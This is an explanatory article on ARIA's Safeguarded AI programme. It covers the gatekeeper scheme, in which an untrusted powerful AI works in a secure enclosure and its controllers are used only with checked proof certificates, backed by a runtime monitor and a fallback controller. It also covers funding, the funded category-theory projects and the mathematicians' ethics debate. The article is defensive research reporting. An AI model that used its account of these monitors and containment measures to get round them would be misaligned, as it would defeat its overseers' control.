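# Category theorists and formal-methods researchers in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

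## What ARIA set out to build

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK Parliament created to fund high-risk research. ARIA gives its programme directors wide discretion over what to fund, and it calls the people they fund Creators. The programme started in 2024 with £59m in funding and runs to the end of 2027. Its first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", wanted to show that an AI system could run something dangerous, such as an electricity grid, under a mathematical guarantee of safety. Such a guarantee requires an exact description of the grid and of whatever affects it. ARIA therefore addressed its first call for proposals to category theorists, logicians, probability theorists and verification researchers, who study how exact descriptions fit together.

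Verification is part of formal methods, the field of proving mathematically that software, hardware or a controller behaves as specified. Unlike a test, which tries only some cases, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, points to a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. Its engineers built formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), into real machines including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attack by testers. The drawback was the labour of proving, which has scaled poorly with the size of the system.

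*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan, begins by criticising how developers check AI models. They either give a model a finite list of questions and count the unsafe answers, or ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving. Failures found this way are good evidence of danger, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because users will later try prompts that the testers never thought of. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions, and he expected AI to do the work of proving it.

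In May 2024 Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the general approach in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper divides the approach into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It also compares AI with bridges. By its figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

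### The gatekeeper, step by step

One of the early demonstrations Dalrymple had in mind was balancing a power grid. Supply has to match demand from second to second. When it doesn't, the frequency of the current drifts, and if it drifts too far, equipment disconnects automatically, causing a blackout. An operator might want an AI controller to decide when large batteries charge and discharge.

The work starts with a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. Engineers write it with AI assistants. For the grid, it would contain equations for lines and generators, probability distributions for wind and demand, and ranges of possible values, without probabilities, where nobody has good statistics. Human experts then audit the model because every later step depends on it.

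The next component is the specification, which states what behaviour is acceptable. It might require that, from any normal starting state, the frequency has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its safe band within the next hour. That requirement makes sense only inside a world model. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, engineers can verify only how the controller's outputs relate to its inputs, and a blackout is neither an input nor an output. Dalrymple also wanted specifications that handle blame, for instance by limiting the probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The people affected were to decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

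A powerful AI then looks for a controller that meets the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for a machine-learning team, describes this AI as a highly advanced system that is unsafe to deploy directly and works inside a secure enclosure. It must produce the controller, typically a neural network, and a proof certificate, which is a mathematical object that lets a simple program confirm the claim of safety. Certificates work because many answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97, without knowing how the factors were found.

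Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, few enough for people to understand in full. When a proof fails, the software should return a counterexample, such as a windless evening on which the batteries run flat, and the AI tries again. In this arrangement, which Dalrymple called a gatekeeper, the operator uses the AI's output only if it comes with a safety guarantee that has passed the check. People have to trust the world model, the specification and the checker, but they don't have to trust the AI or understand how it reached its answer.

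Checking continues after deployment. A monitor compares incoming measurements with what the world model allows, and a backup controller takes over if the safety check on the main controller fails. The backup gives up performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. On the grid, it might hold the batteries in reserve and call on gas plants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call to theorists, describes training such backups as the most promising route to certifiable controllers. The backup has to be safe only when starting from states that the main controller could reach in the next short stretch of time, which is far easier to prove than that a clever controller never errs.

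### What the guarantee says

Put exactly, the guarantee concerns a class C of probabilistic models and a limit p that society has set:

P(harm in M) ≤ p, for every model M in C.

The scheme uses a class of models because people often know too little to justify a single probability distribution. Suppose the engineers have years of data on demand but know only that a new type of home battery responds in somewhere between one and five seconds. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities, like that about the battery, Knightian, and uncertainty with probabilities Bayesian. Under ARIA's scheme, the engineers put one model for each response time into C instead of inventing a distribution, and the proof has to cover the worst of them. Widening the class makes it more credible but also makes proofs harder. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a set of possibilities for human behaviour too,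 because no one can model people both legibly and accurately. The world model lists things people might do, and the verifier has to deal with each.

If the real grid behaves like none of the models in C, the certificate does not apply to it. The framework paper includes a rough way to discount for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a controller proven to meet its specification over n steps will do so in reality. For an hour of one-second steps and a model that goes wrong once in 100,000 steps, that is about 96 per cent. Keeping the model's own errors within the specification's limit of one failure in a million would require an ε of around three in ten billion. The reliability of the guarantee therefore depends much more on the quality of the model than on the rigour of the proof.

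Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every argument for safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. That is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions to hidden ones, but explicit assumptions can still be inaccurate, and critics of the approach have focused on this problem.

The word "guarantee" also covers more than proof. The framework paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative assurance, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read, and recommends level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Dalrymple accepted levels 7 to 9 in his revised plan. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A level 7 verifier searches for failures and would cover every case if it ran forever, but when it stops, it gives no bound on what it has missed. The plan's subtitle also changed,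 from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design".

### Boxes, wires and categories

No one could write a model of a national grid in one piece, so separate teams describe the wind farms, cables and customers, and somebody joins the descriptions. A method is compositional if it derives facts about the whole from facts about the parts and how they connect. Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such joining in general.

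A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If an arrow f runs from A to B and an arrow g from B to C, they compose into an arrow g ∘ f from A to C. In a chain of three or more arrows, the result is the same whichever pair is composed first. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Because the definition requires only this, it fits many subjects. Objects might be types of signal and arrows the devices that turn one signal into another, or objects might be sets and arrows the functions between them. A theorem about categories in general holds for both.

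A string diagram draws this with the objects as wires and the arrows as boxes. Picture two boxes on the left, one above the other. Into the upper box, "wind farm", runs a wire marked "wind speed", and out of it runs "power supplied". Into the lower box, "households", runs "temperature", and out runs "power drawn". Both outgoing wires enter a third box on the right, "network", from which a single wire leaves: "frequency". The picture is a formula, which on one line reads

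network ∘ (wind farm ⊗ households),

where ⊗ means "side by side". Sliding a box along its wire leaves the formula's meaning as it was. Mathematicians have proved that such redrawing is safe, so an engineer can calculate with the picture itself.

The wires can also be used to combine proved facts about the boxes. If the wind farm's team has proved that the farm supplies between 20 and 30 megawatts, and the households' team has proved that the households draw between 22 and 28, then the surplus reaching the network lies between −8 and +8 megawatts. No one needs to look inside either box to work this out. If the wind farm's owner later replaces its box with a more detailed diagram that has the same wires and stays within the same limits, the conclusion still holds. ARIA wanted certificates to have this property too, so that a small change to one component would need only a small change to the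 proof about the whole system.

### Why ARIA bet on category theory

But engineers in different trades write their models in different languages. A logistics planner may use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places whenever an event fires. An electrical engineer draws a circuit or writes differential equations, and a statistician builds a network of conditional probabilities. Dalrymple listed more than twenty such languages that he hoped to unify, including large language models, which count as probabilistic programs for this purpose. In his example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the pattern of demand on the grid, and a vaccine programme changes the epidemic, so a safety argument for the grid may have to combine models of the grid, the epidemic and the vaccine programme.

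He asked for what he called a meta-ontology, a framework in which people and AI systems could build whatever models a task requires, rather than a single fixed list of the kinds of thing in the world. In support, he cited *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that argues against building human knowledge into AI by hand.

ARIA bet that diagrams could be that framework. Ammann describes Petri nets, circuits and hybrid automata (systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches) as diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning collections of objects related under specific rules. Differential equations fit if each box holds one component's equations and a wire forces two components to share a variable. In a probabilistic model, the box holds a conditional probability. If one theory can define what joining boxes means in all these cases, programmers need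 to build the storage, version control and proof rules only once.

Drawing different models as the same kind of diagram is easier than combining them. A wire in a circuit carries voltage and current with no fixed direction; an arrow in a probabilistic network runs one way; a place in a Petri net holds a whole number of tokens. The diagrams alone do not determine what should happen when one is connected to another, and in 2024 no one had a general answer. Dalrymple's appendix lists open questions, including how to compose systems that drift continuously, jump at random and switch between modes. ARIA asked theorists for three ways of combining models, including models of different kinds: as alternative regimes with transitions between them, as systems running in parallel that must agree on a shared boundary, and as a chain in which one system's behaviour sets the parameters of the next. The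 answers were to go into a single dissertation-length definition of the languages, which programmers would then implement.

ARIA wrote that, in the best case, its way of representing uncertain knowledge could have an impact comparable to that of the relational model of databases. The computer scientist Edgar Codd proposed that model in 1970. It treats stored data as tables with an exact algebra for combining them, so a program can request data regardless of how the machine stores it. The query language SQL grew out of Codd's model, and many people now use it without having heard of the algebra. Ammann repeated the comparison in 2026, with AI agents instead of humans as the heaviest users. The comparison describes the ambition well, though Codd's task was easier because his data were certain and all had the same form.

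### Strands and money

Dalrymple intended each main part of the programme to counter a sceptical claim. The theory and software were meant to counter the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, the machine learning the claim that training an AI to meet such a specification would never be worthwhile, and the applications the claim that no one would use the result. Success meant demonstrating a system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

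The larger aim was for rival states and companies to agree to run superhuman AI only inside such safeguards. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that they could rationally do so, provided the research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems captured more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Both thresholds depend on the model's assumptions.

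ARIA planned to spend relatively little on theory, with 10 to 16 awards at the start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the software call, sought three to six teams, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the applications call, sought about ten. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, describes funding for another two to six teams to work on sociotechnical integration, which covers how the people affected should agree on acceptable risks. The largest award was for a non-profit organisation that would train the specialised AI.

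| Strand | Number in 2024 | Number since May 2026 | Sums in the original calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | TA1.1 | TA1.1 | up to £3.5m, then an estimated £1.9m |
| Software | TA1.2, TA1.3 | TA1.2, TA1.3 | £14.2m |
| Sociotechnical integration | TA1.4 | TA1.4 | £3.4m (first phase) |
| Machine learning | TA2 | none (cancelled) | £1m, then £18m |
| Applications | TA3 | TA2 | £5.4m, then £8.4m |

These sums total roughly £55.8m, about £3m less than the programme's total, and the applications call gives the second-phase figure as £8.4m in one place and £8.2m in another. After cancelling the machine-learning strand in November 2025, ARIA moved the strand's £18m to the theory and software side. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists £22m for eight cybersecurity projects under the new TA2.

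## How the mathematicians were recruited, and why some stayed away

### Two meetings before the call

Dalrymple began looking for mathematicians before ARIA had published a call for proposals. In December 2023 he held a workshop to find research problems worth funding. The format worked well, so he repeated it with small changes in Birmingham on 4 and 5 March 2024. ARIA publishes summaries of such discussions to keep competition fair. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) explains that he chose the Birmingham guests to start a new research community. He wanted it to centre on applied category theory, which uses category theory to model things outside mathematics, with links to formal verification, AI safety and machine learning. He also wanted the community to be centred in the UK, and to include as wide a range of places, genders and institutions as possible without losing focus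 or quality.

Three working sessions took up more than seven hours of the two days. Any guest could propose a topic. Before each session, the guests voted for as many topics as they liked, and two to four topics went forward. This method, called approval voting, let them support other promising topics without abandoning their favourite. They voted with their eyes closed, so nobody could copy a famous colleague. The guests then chose their own groups, each of which had a whiteboard and a facilitator who kept time. Dalrymple hoped that every group would end by agreeing on one problem that one or a few students could tackle in 3 to 24 months.

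The groups worked on six topics. Several involved double categories, which have two kinds of arrow between the same objects. One kind of arrow can stand for systems, which join end to end, and the other for the step from a detailed description to a simpler one. Another group identified three places where the mathematics would connect to machine learning. A world model and a specification could serve as a prompt for an AI. A verifier could produce a score during training, so that the AI learns to build controllers that are easier to verify. Finally, an AI could refine the world model and the specification.

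Afterwards, Dalrymple described what he called an emerging consensus on how to organise the languages. Systems would form one double category and specifications another. Both would translate into the same kind of mathematical object, roughly a collection of possible behaviours with a record of how each looks at the system's boundaries. A proof certificate would be an arrow from the system to the specification, matching each behaviour of the system to one the specification allows.

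The projects that later won funding closely matched these discussions. One applies double categories to systems, and another applies them to specification languages. Five of the six people who gave short talks in Birmingham became members of funded teams, four of them in the same Oxford group. Dalrymple had invited people because they were already strong in these areas, so the overlap does not prove favouritism. But the guests had heard his thinking in early March, while anyone who learned of it from the call had just under seven weeks to turn it into a proposal.

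### What applicants had to supply

The call opened on 11 April 2024 and closed at noon on 28 May. ARIA started with theory because, as Dalrymple wrote, most of the programme depended on whether the theoretical work made progress. He warned that ARIA did not expect to fund any proposal that claimed to meet all the aims at once. Applicants had to pick a subproblem whose solution the best overall plan might well need, even though nobody yet knew what that plan was. They didn't have to understand every concept in the call. Mathematicians who model the world have split into groups that don't know each other's ideas, and Dalrymple hoped to fix this by putting them in one programme.

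Each proposal had to state its problem with several formal criteria, precise enough in principle to write in a proof assistant such as Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs. For instance, a team proposing a new way to combine two uncertain models could list as criteria that the order of combination makes no difference, that ordinary probability is a special case, and that a bound proved for the parts carries over to the whole. Each of these is a theorem that the team either proves or doesn't, so ARIA can tell whether the project succeeded even if it can't judge the mathematics in detail.

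Applicants also had to show which criteria earlier work failed to meet, compare two or three possible approaches, and explain how and why the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA. Without this last condition, a theorist could have described almost any research already under way as relevant to modelling.

Researchers on theory projects often find out midway that they have asked the wrong question, and the call allowed for this by letting a team change its problem after talking to Dalrymple and probably to other teams. At least one project's title has changed since the awards. Alex Kavvos's project at the University of Bristol began as "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models" and is now called "Event Structures as World Models".

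In its call, ARIA encouraged teams to put early-career researchers in charge and offered to buy more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time, so that professors could set other work aside. It also invited makers of maths videos and interactive tutorials to explain the more arcane ideas to engineers, though none of the projects it later listed is mainly of this kind. Software was out of scope except for early experiments, and ARIA was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probability or causal reasoning. Dalrymple largely made the choice, with advice from reviewers inside and outside ARIA, and had to judge the set of projects as a whole. He looked for proposals that were outstanding on some criteria, even if weaker on others.

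Dalrymple wanted the languages to do much more than cover the required kinds of model, and he used "should" for higher priorities and "could" for lower ones. World models "should" combine different kinds of uncertainty, and the language "should" have version control. The language "could" check at least two kinds of proof certificate, work with a neural network of a hundred million parameters without treating it as a black box, and express that one model exactly simulates another, safely simplifies it or approximates it within a measured distance. Dalrymple then named eleven mathematical themes that he would welcome, more than half of them from category theory. He added that the list should encourage people in those fields without putting off anyone else.

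### Open results and a survey of peers

Everything that came out of the theory strand had to be free for others to use. Teams had to publish papers under a Creative Commons licence that required only attribution. They had to release software under two permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2, and users could choose either. Teams that patented something had to promise not to use the patent aggressively. Dalrymple wanted a community to form around the tools, with users in climate modelling, insurance and macroeconomics as well as AI. The same terms meant that nobody, including the mathematicians, could decide later who may use the work.

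To judge progress, ARIA planned to survey all Creators confidentially twice a year. The survey would cover whether each team used other teams' results, whether other teams used its results, how its peers rated it as a collaborator, and whether people outside the programme were excited by its work. Dalrymple wanted the answers to approximate each team's Shapley value, which in cooperative game theory is a member's share of the value of a joint effort.

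Imagine that the teams join one at a time. Each newcomer gets credit for the value it adds to the teams already there. Since that depends on who came first, the Shapley value takes the average over every possible order:

Shapley value of team i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of teams that joined before i, and v(S) is what S could achieve alone.

Suppose teams A and B are each developing a way to represent uncertainty, and team C is writing a proof checker that needs either one. A checker with a representation is worth 6 points, and anything less is worth nothing. The three teams can join in six orders. C completes a working set in the four where it doesn't come first, so its Shapley value is 4/6 × 6 = 4. A completes the set only in the order C, A, B, and B only in the order C, B, A, so they get 1 point each. If ARIA instead scored each team by what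 ARIA would lose without it, A and B would both get zero, because each can replace the other. The Shapley value gives them some credit, which suits a programme that deliberately funds rival approaches.

No one could calculate it exactly for a programme with 22 teams, because ARIA would have to know what each of about four million possible combinations of teams would have achieved. The survey's questions are sensible substitutes, but they favour results that colleagues can use immediately over a deep theorem whose value will become clear only once the final language exists.

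### The 22 projects

ARIA had planned 10 to 16 theory projects, but by August 2026 its programme page listed 22, with 15 labelled "active" and 7 "closed". ARIA's *Funded projects*, a page from September 2026, lists the same seven closed projects. Dalrymple, who founded the programme, chose the teams. The table sorts all 22 projects by their main mathematical tool, following ARIA's descriptions of the teams, although several projects use more than one.

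| Lead | Institution | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Categories for systems and languages** | | | |
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Double categories for joining models of systems | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Double categories for specification languages | Active |
| Nicola Gambino | Manchester | Profunctors, a generalised kind of relation | Active |
| David Corfield | Independent | Philosophy with applied category theory | Active |
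| Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | A type theory for programming with categories | Closed |
| **Probability and string diagrams** | | | |
| Sam Staton | Oxford | Categorical probability for world models | Active |
| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | Diagrams that combine probability and logic | Active |
| Ohad Kammar | Edinburgh | One mathematical setting for random processes | Closed |
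| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | Complete rules for probabilistic diagrams | Closed |
| **Quantitative logics and types** | | | |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | A logic for verified machine learning | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | Pisa | Distances between the behaviours of systems | Active |
| Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard | Kent | Types that limit the cost of random programs | Active |
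| Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | A logic for random programs that run in parallel | Closed |
| **Petri nets and concurrency** | | | |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Petri nets that switch between modes | Active |
| Alex Kavvos | Bristol | Event structures as world models | Active |
| Nobuko Yoshida | Oxford | Protocols for components that behave unpredictably | Closed |
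| **Certificates and automated checking** | | | |
| Mirco Giacobbe | Birmingham | Certificates from quantities that on average never rise | Active |
| Alessandro Abate | Oxford | Certificates for AI agents | Active |
| Radu Calinescu | York | A common framework for checking random models | Active |
| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Faster calculations for verifying neural networks | Closed |
| **Learning theory and complexity science** | | | |
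| Vanessa Kosoy | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience | Guarantees for systems that learn | Closed |
| Fernando Rosas | Sussex | The right level of detail for a world model | Active |

ARIA gives no reasons for the closures. The first contracts were to run only until September 2025, so a project may have closed because it was complete. Every group in the table contains both closed and active projects, so ARIA did not abandon any one kind of mathematics. When Ammann took over from Dalrymple, ARIA announced that the contracts, funding and objectives of the theory and software teams would not change. An "active" project is not necessarily working on the programme's central language, because most of the theory teams had stopped doing so by November 2025.

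ARIA's descriptions of the teams name 58 people, four of whom are on two teams. Capucci, for example, leads his own project and works on Komendantskaya and Atkey's logic, and Abate is also on Giacobbe's team. Of the 22 projects, six have leads outside universities, two of whom are independent researchers, and three are led from universities in Italy and Estonia. Applicants from abroad had to explain how their work would benefit the UK.

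ARIA's intake of 58 was large for a small field, though many of the 58 come from other fields. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026) reports that more than 100 mathematicians have taken up applied category theory since 2011. In the forum thread *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, started by the pseudonymous Moby-Dick (2026), the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that most people working on both AI safety and category theory were involved in the programme. Another participant pointed out an exception, agent foundations, whose researchers look for the right definitions of ideas such as "agent" and increasingly use the same mathematics.

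ARIA has not published the number of applicants, so outsiders can't tell how selective the competition was. It hasn't published a list of second-phase theory awards either. ARIA planned to decide in March 2025 on a second phase, also open to newcomers, that would run from September 2025 to September 2026. But the archive of calls for Dalrymple's programme contains only the theory call of April 2024, which suggests an open second round never took place. According to the revised plan from Dalrymple's successor, ARIA had committed all the money for theory and software by May 2026.

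### Grants and new organisations

The £3.5m for the first year would have given 10 teams £350,000 each, or 16 teams about £219,000. Spread over 22 projects, it averages £159,000, unless ARIA raised the total. The grants varied widely. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists £682,000 for Staton's project, £234,000 for Abate's and £85,000 for Yoshida's. Staton's grant supports nine named people, the largest group in the strand. If ARIA kept to its limit, the three Oxford projects took 29 per cent of the money and the other nineteen averaged about £130,000.

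The programme also led mathematicians to set up organisations outside universities. The Topos Institute in Berkeley, California, does research in category theory and its applications. Three of its young researchers, Myers, Sophie Libkind and Owen Lynch, wrote the proposal on double categories, and when ARIA funded it they planned to move to Britain to work at a second branch, Topos Research UK. *Category theorists in AI* (Baez 2025), a draft posted to a forum for comments, places the branch in Oxford and names further staff. David Corfield, the philosopher among the Creators, replied that the programme employed many more category theorists than Baez had found, including a category-theoretic philosopher.

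The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, or Glaive, is a non-profit company that applies category theory to checking AI systems. In the finished version of his post, *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) lists six people there, including Jade Master, Neil Ghani and Jules Hedges, and reports that they are designing programming languages based on category theory.

Glaive's project is one of the seven labelled "closed", but its people have continued working. Master now leads a company called Coherence Research, which develops a type of Petri net for modelling uncertain systems. *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, her appeal on the donor-funding website Manifund, records £279,000 from ARIA and says the company has continued into the programme's third phase. Glaive itself has won a two-year grant from Renaissance Philanthropy to study machine-written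 proofs.

ARIA pays Coherence Research in arrears, so Master also used the appeal to ask donors for a cash float to pay bills on time, and for money to continue working after the one-year contract. A university can wait for a grant payment more easily than a company with a handful of staff. Independent organisations let young researchers lead projects without a permanent academic post, but leave them more exposed if the funder changes its mind.

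Category theorists had other offers at the time. According to Baez, the founder of the start-up Symbolica hired several of them after a position paper on category theory and deep learning helped to attract $30m from the investor Vinod Khosla. Baez says the founder continued to prefer his own approach and eventually fired some of the mathematicians. ARIA offered smaller sums than Symbolica, but its results would be public and its director had chosen category theory himself.

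### The argument over taking part

Category theorists began arguing about outside funding before most of ARIA's projects started. In August 2024, Magnus (2024) asked in *Evil*, a thread on the same forum, what harm applied category theory could possibly do. Baez answered that it was then no riskier than other applied mathematics, but that people who had always thought of their work as pure were suddenly facing questions that applied mathematicians had faced for years. The US Defense Department had given large grants for homotopy type theory, a neighbouring field, and the US military and a few technology billionaires had so far provided most of the Topos Institute's funding.

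Cole Comfort, another participant, thought that both the hopes and the fears were exaggerated. He considered it "a delusion of grandeur" to believe that this research would probably be useful outside academia and that anyone could predict its effects. He expected the overwhelming majority of it to produce nothing of concrete value for a very long time. If he is right, the mathematics can't do much harm either. Hedges also linked usefulness to harm, writing that the risk of evil use exactly equals the potential for any use. He compared category theorists to people who make hammers, which can build houses or smash skulls.

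Baez did not fully accept that comparison. In his view, mathematics becomes applied when it affects people who don't care about it and may not know it exists, and some category theorists were already applying their tools in software for epidemiology and AI. At that point, he thought, a mathematician had to decide whether to join in and try to influence the work or stand back. Practitioners have been slow to adopt such software, which gives Comfort's view some support. Baez also argued that mathematicians who accept an organisation's money may lend it legitimacy, even if their mathematics is useless.

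Lynch, whose work ARIA was about to fund, argued that category theory favours good uses. He wrote that its main benefit is to help large groups understand each other's models, and that large groups are easier to coordinate for good than for evil. Kevin Carlson objected that groups can also coordinate against outsiders, and Capucci added that people often rally others to a harmful cause by presenting it as a good one. Lynch conceded much of this but still preferred mathematics that lets many people inspect a model to mathematics that makes a few experts more powerful. His argument works best for open models that the public can examine, since a company or an army could use the same tools privately.

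In February 2025, Tom Leinster, a category theorist at the University of Edinburgh, expressed suspicion of ARIA in the comments below Baez's post. He said that the agency had very quickly gone from not existing to being a major funder, and that its emails were full of management jargon and didn't explain in plain English what it did. He also thought it had links to the military and intelligence world, having read somewhere that it was trying to be a British DARPA. He asked Corfield what ARIA was like to work with.

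Corfield replied that it had mostly been great fun discussing ideas with so many people who think in terms of categories. He had seen nothing troublesome and considered the programme's goal ambitious and worthy. His reply is useful first-hand evidence of how ARIA treats its mathematicians, but it doesn't settle Leinster's concern about the funder's purposes and connections, which a theorist several steps away from any application would be unlikely to see.

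Julian Rohrhuber, who had written to a mailing list for category theorists, cited a paper in which the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that cryptographers can no more escape moral responsibility for their work than nuclear physicists could after the Second World War. Rohrhuber thought this applied especially strongly to category theorists working in AI, because AI is part of a kind of arms race. He also recalled the influential mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who left his research institute in France and took up pacifist work.

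Baez stayed out partly because he disliked fashionable topics and thought people were using AI mainly to make the rich and powerful richer and more powerful. He was glad Britain was paying for safeguarded AI and not just AI, and he thought good mathematicians would make success more likely. But he was pessimistic about AI safety in general, because it seemed to be losing out to the race to build AI as fast as possible.

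Baez explained his position more fully in August 2025, when 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol. Topos used the meeting to demonstrate how to build models in CatColab, its new software based on category theory. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) said he was watching "with fascination and profoundly mixed emotions". One reader, Colin Rust, replied that any safety technique may also make AI more capable, but that someone aiming at safety is still more likely to promote it than someone aiming at capability.

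Baez agreed that it was on average safer for category theorists to work on safeguards than on making AI more powerful, but objected that these were not the only two choices. They could stay out of AI, or out of applications altogether, or choose applications they thought likely to do good, as Leinster had done for a time with measures of biodiversity and Baez was doing with epidemiology. He saw three attitudes a mathematician could take: do powerful applied work and try to nudge it towards good uses, avoid such work if the possible harm is large, or stop worrying and let history decide. He rejected the last as a wilful refusal of responsibility and wavered between the other two. He wrote that the mathematics of music would be safe and beautiful, but that doing only that would feel like shirking.

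Baez could decline to work on the programme, but he could not stop it from drawing on theorems he had published long before. He had helped to develop a way of treating a system as something with open ends that join to other systems, and his team used it to model disease. The same idea then inspired Myers's work, on which ARIA's programme relies heavily.

Capucci, replying to him, also assumed that mathematicians can't control how such abstract work is used, and concluded that they should therefore take part. He thought that hiding in an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society had given them, and that the best they could do was present their work in ways that encourage good applications and be politically active. He described the programme as the next generation of control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves, and said that much of the transition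 to clean energy depends on balancing electricity grids well. He admitted that much of the work combines existing methods, and that the new part is mostly combining them all at once. He thought the programme would do more good than harm, but allowed that he might be "young and delusional".

Capucci and Baez disagree less about the dangers than about what those dangers oblige a person to do. Capucci is concerned with the good that would go undone if mathematicians stayed away, while Baez wants to be able to answer for the work he chooses to do. Capucci's position is the stronger one if the programme produces something that people use on real grids, since the benefit he has in mind depends on that. It would be weaker if the theory were used mainly to make AI more capable. Neither outcome had occurred when they wrote, and the open licences meant that neither man could choose which one would.

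The programme's next big meeting, in November 2025, brought 60 people to Edinburgh for a week. Baez wrote on his blog, Azimuth, in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), that they were meeting ten minutes' walk from him and that much of the mathematics was partly his, but that he was happier just watching. He had arranged to see Myers the next day, who wanted to talk about octonions (an exotic number system) and particle physics.

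## Building models of large systems from parts: double categories

Myers's double operadic theory of systems is a general account of how models join into larger models and how one model can stand in for another. He develops it with his Topos colleagues Sophie Libkind and Owen Lynch, and Matteo Capucci builds on it. ARIA kept the theory when it narrowed the theory strand in November 2025. Baez listed it on Azimuth as one of three parts the main project would concentrate on.

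Researchers disagree about what a system is, and in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) see no need to settle the matter. They ask only that each field answer the same six questions: what counts as a system, what its interface is, how interfaces can interact, how an interaction combines several systems into one, what it means for one system to simulate or simplify another, and when such comparisons carry over to the larger system. They call a set of answers a systems theory, and their mathematics describes what all such theories have in common.

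### Interfaces, systems and wirings

Take two neighbouring regions of an electricity grid. Let x be the distance of the first region's frequency from its normal value, and y the same for the second. In a much simplified model, each region corrects its own error at a rate of 2 and picks up error from its neighbour with strength c:

x' = −2x + cy
y' = cx − 2y

Here x' and y' are the rates at which x and y change, and time runs in seconds.

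A team that models only the first region knows nothing about y. It writes x' = −2x + ca, where a is an input that somebody else will supply, and it lets outsiders see x. What outsiders can see and what they can supply make up the interface, which in this case is one number in each direction. The system is whatever lies behind the interface. In the simplest case it has a set S of states and two functions:

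v: S → O, which gives the observation that outsiders see,
u: S × A → S, which gives the next state from the present state and an input.

Computer scientists call this a Moore machine. For a differential equation, u gives a rate of change instead of a next state.

A wiring specifies where each part's input comes from. The grid's wiring connects each region's input to the other region's output. It contains no equations, so it works for any two systems with the right interfaces. Libkind and Myers represent a wiring as a lens, a pair of functions running in opposite directions. One computes the whole system's output from the parts' outputs. The other computes each part's input from the parts' outputs and the whole system's input.

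Models can also be joined by sharing variables. In *Applied Category Theory for Modeling*, Baez illustrates both this method and one-way influence with examples from oceanography. A modeller may compute how fast dead matter sinks from the upper ocean, then use the result in a second model of life on the sea floor. Influence then runs in one direction, as along a lens. But if several species of plankton affect the oxygen in the same water, the modeller treats the oxygen variables in all the plankton models as a single variable. In *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025), Baez argues that one-way influence is more common in machines than in nature, because a physical system that affects another is normally affected in return. The theory of Libkind and Myers covers both ways of joining models, as well as a third, in which modellers glue diagrams such as Petri nets together at chosen points.

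### Why joining and comparing need separate arrows

Suppose another team models the first region in more detail, as two towns with errors p and q. With c = 1, its equations are

p' = −2p + a
q' = −2q + a

and it lets outsiders see the average, (p + q)/2. This average changes at −2 times itself plus a, which is exactly the equation for x. Averaging is therefore a map from the detailed model to the simple one: running the detailed model and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then running the simple model.

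Many things that engineers want to know about a system are maps of this kind. A trajectory of the grid model, for example, is a map from a clock to the model, where the clock is a simple system with the equation t' = 1. The map assigns a state to each moment in a way that obeys the grid's equations. A map from a system that never changes picks out a steady state. Simulations, coarse-grainings and inclusions of a smaller system in a larger one are also maps.

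Wiring combines several systems into a new one, while a map relates two existing systems. An ordinary category has only one kind of arrow, so a theorist has to choose whether the arrows are systems or maps. If the systems are arrows that compose end to end, there is no place for the maps between them. *Structured and Decorated Cospans from the Viewpoint of Double Category Theory* (2023) makes this point about Petri nets, which have useful maps. If the systems are objects and the maps are arrows, composition chains maps together but doesn't describe wiring.

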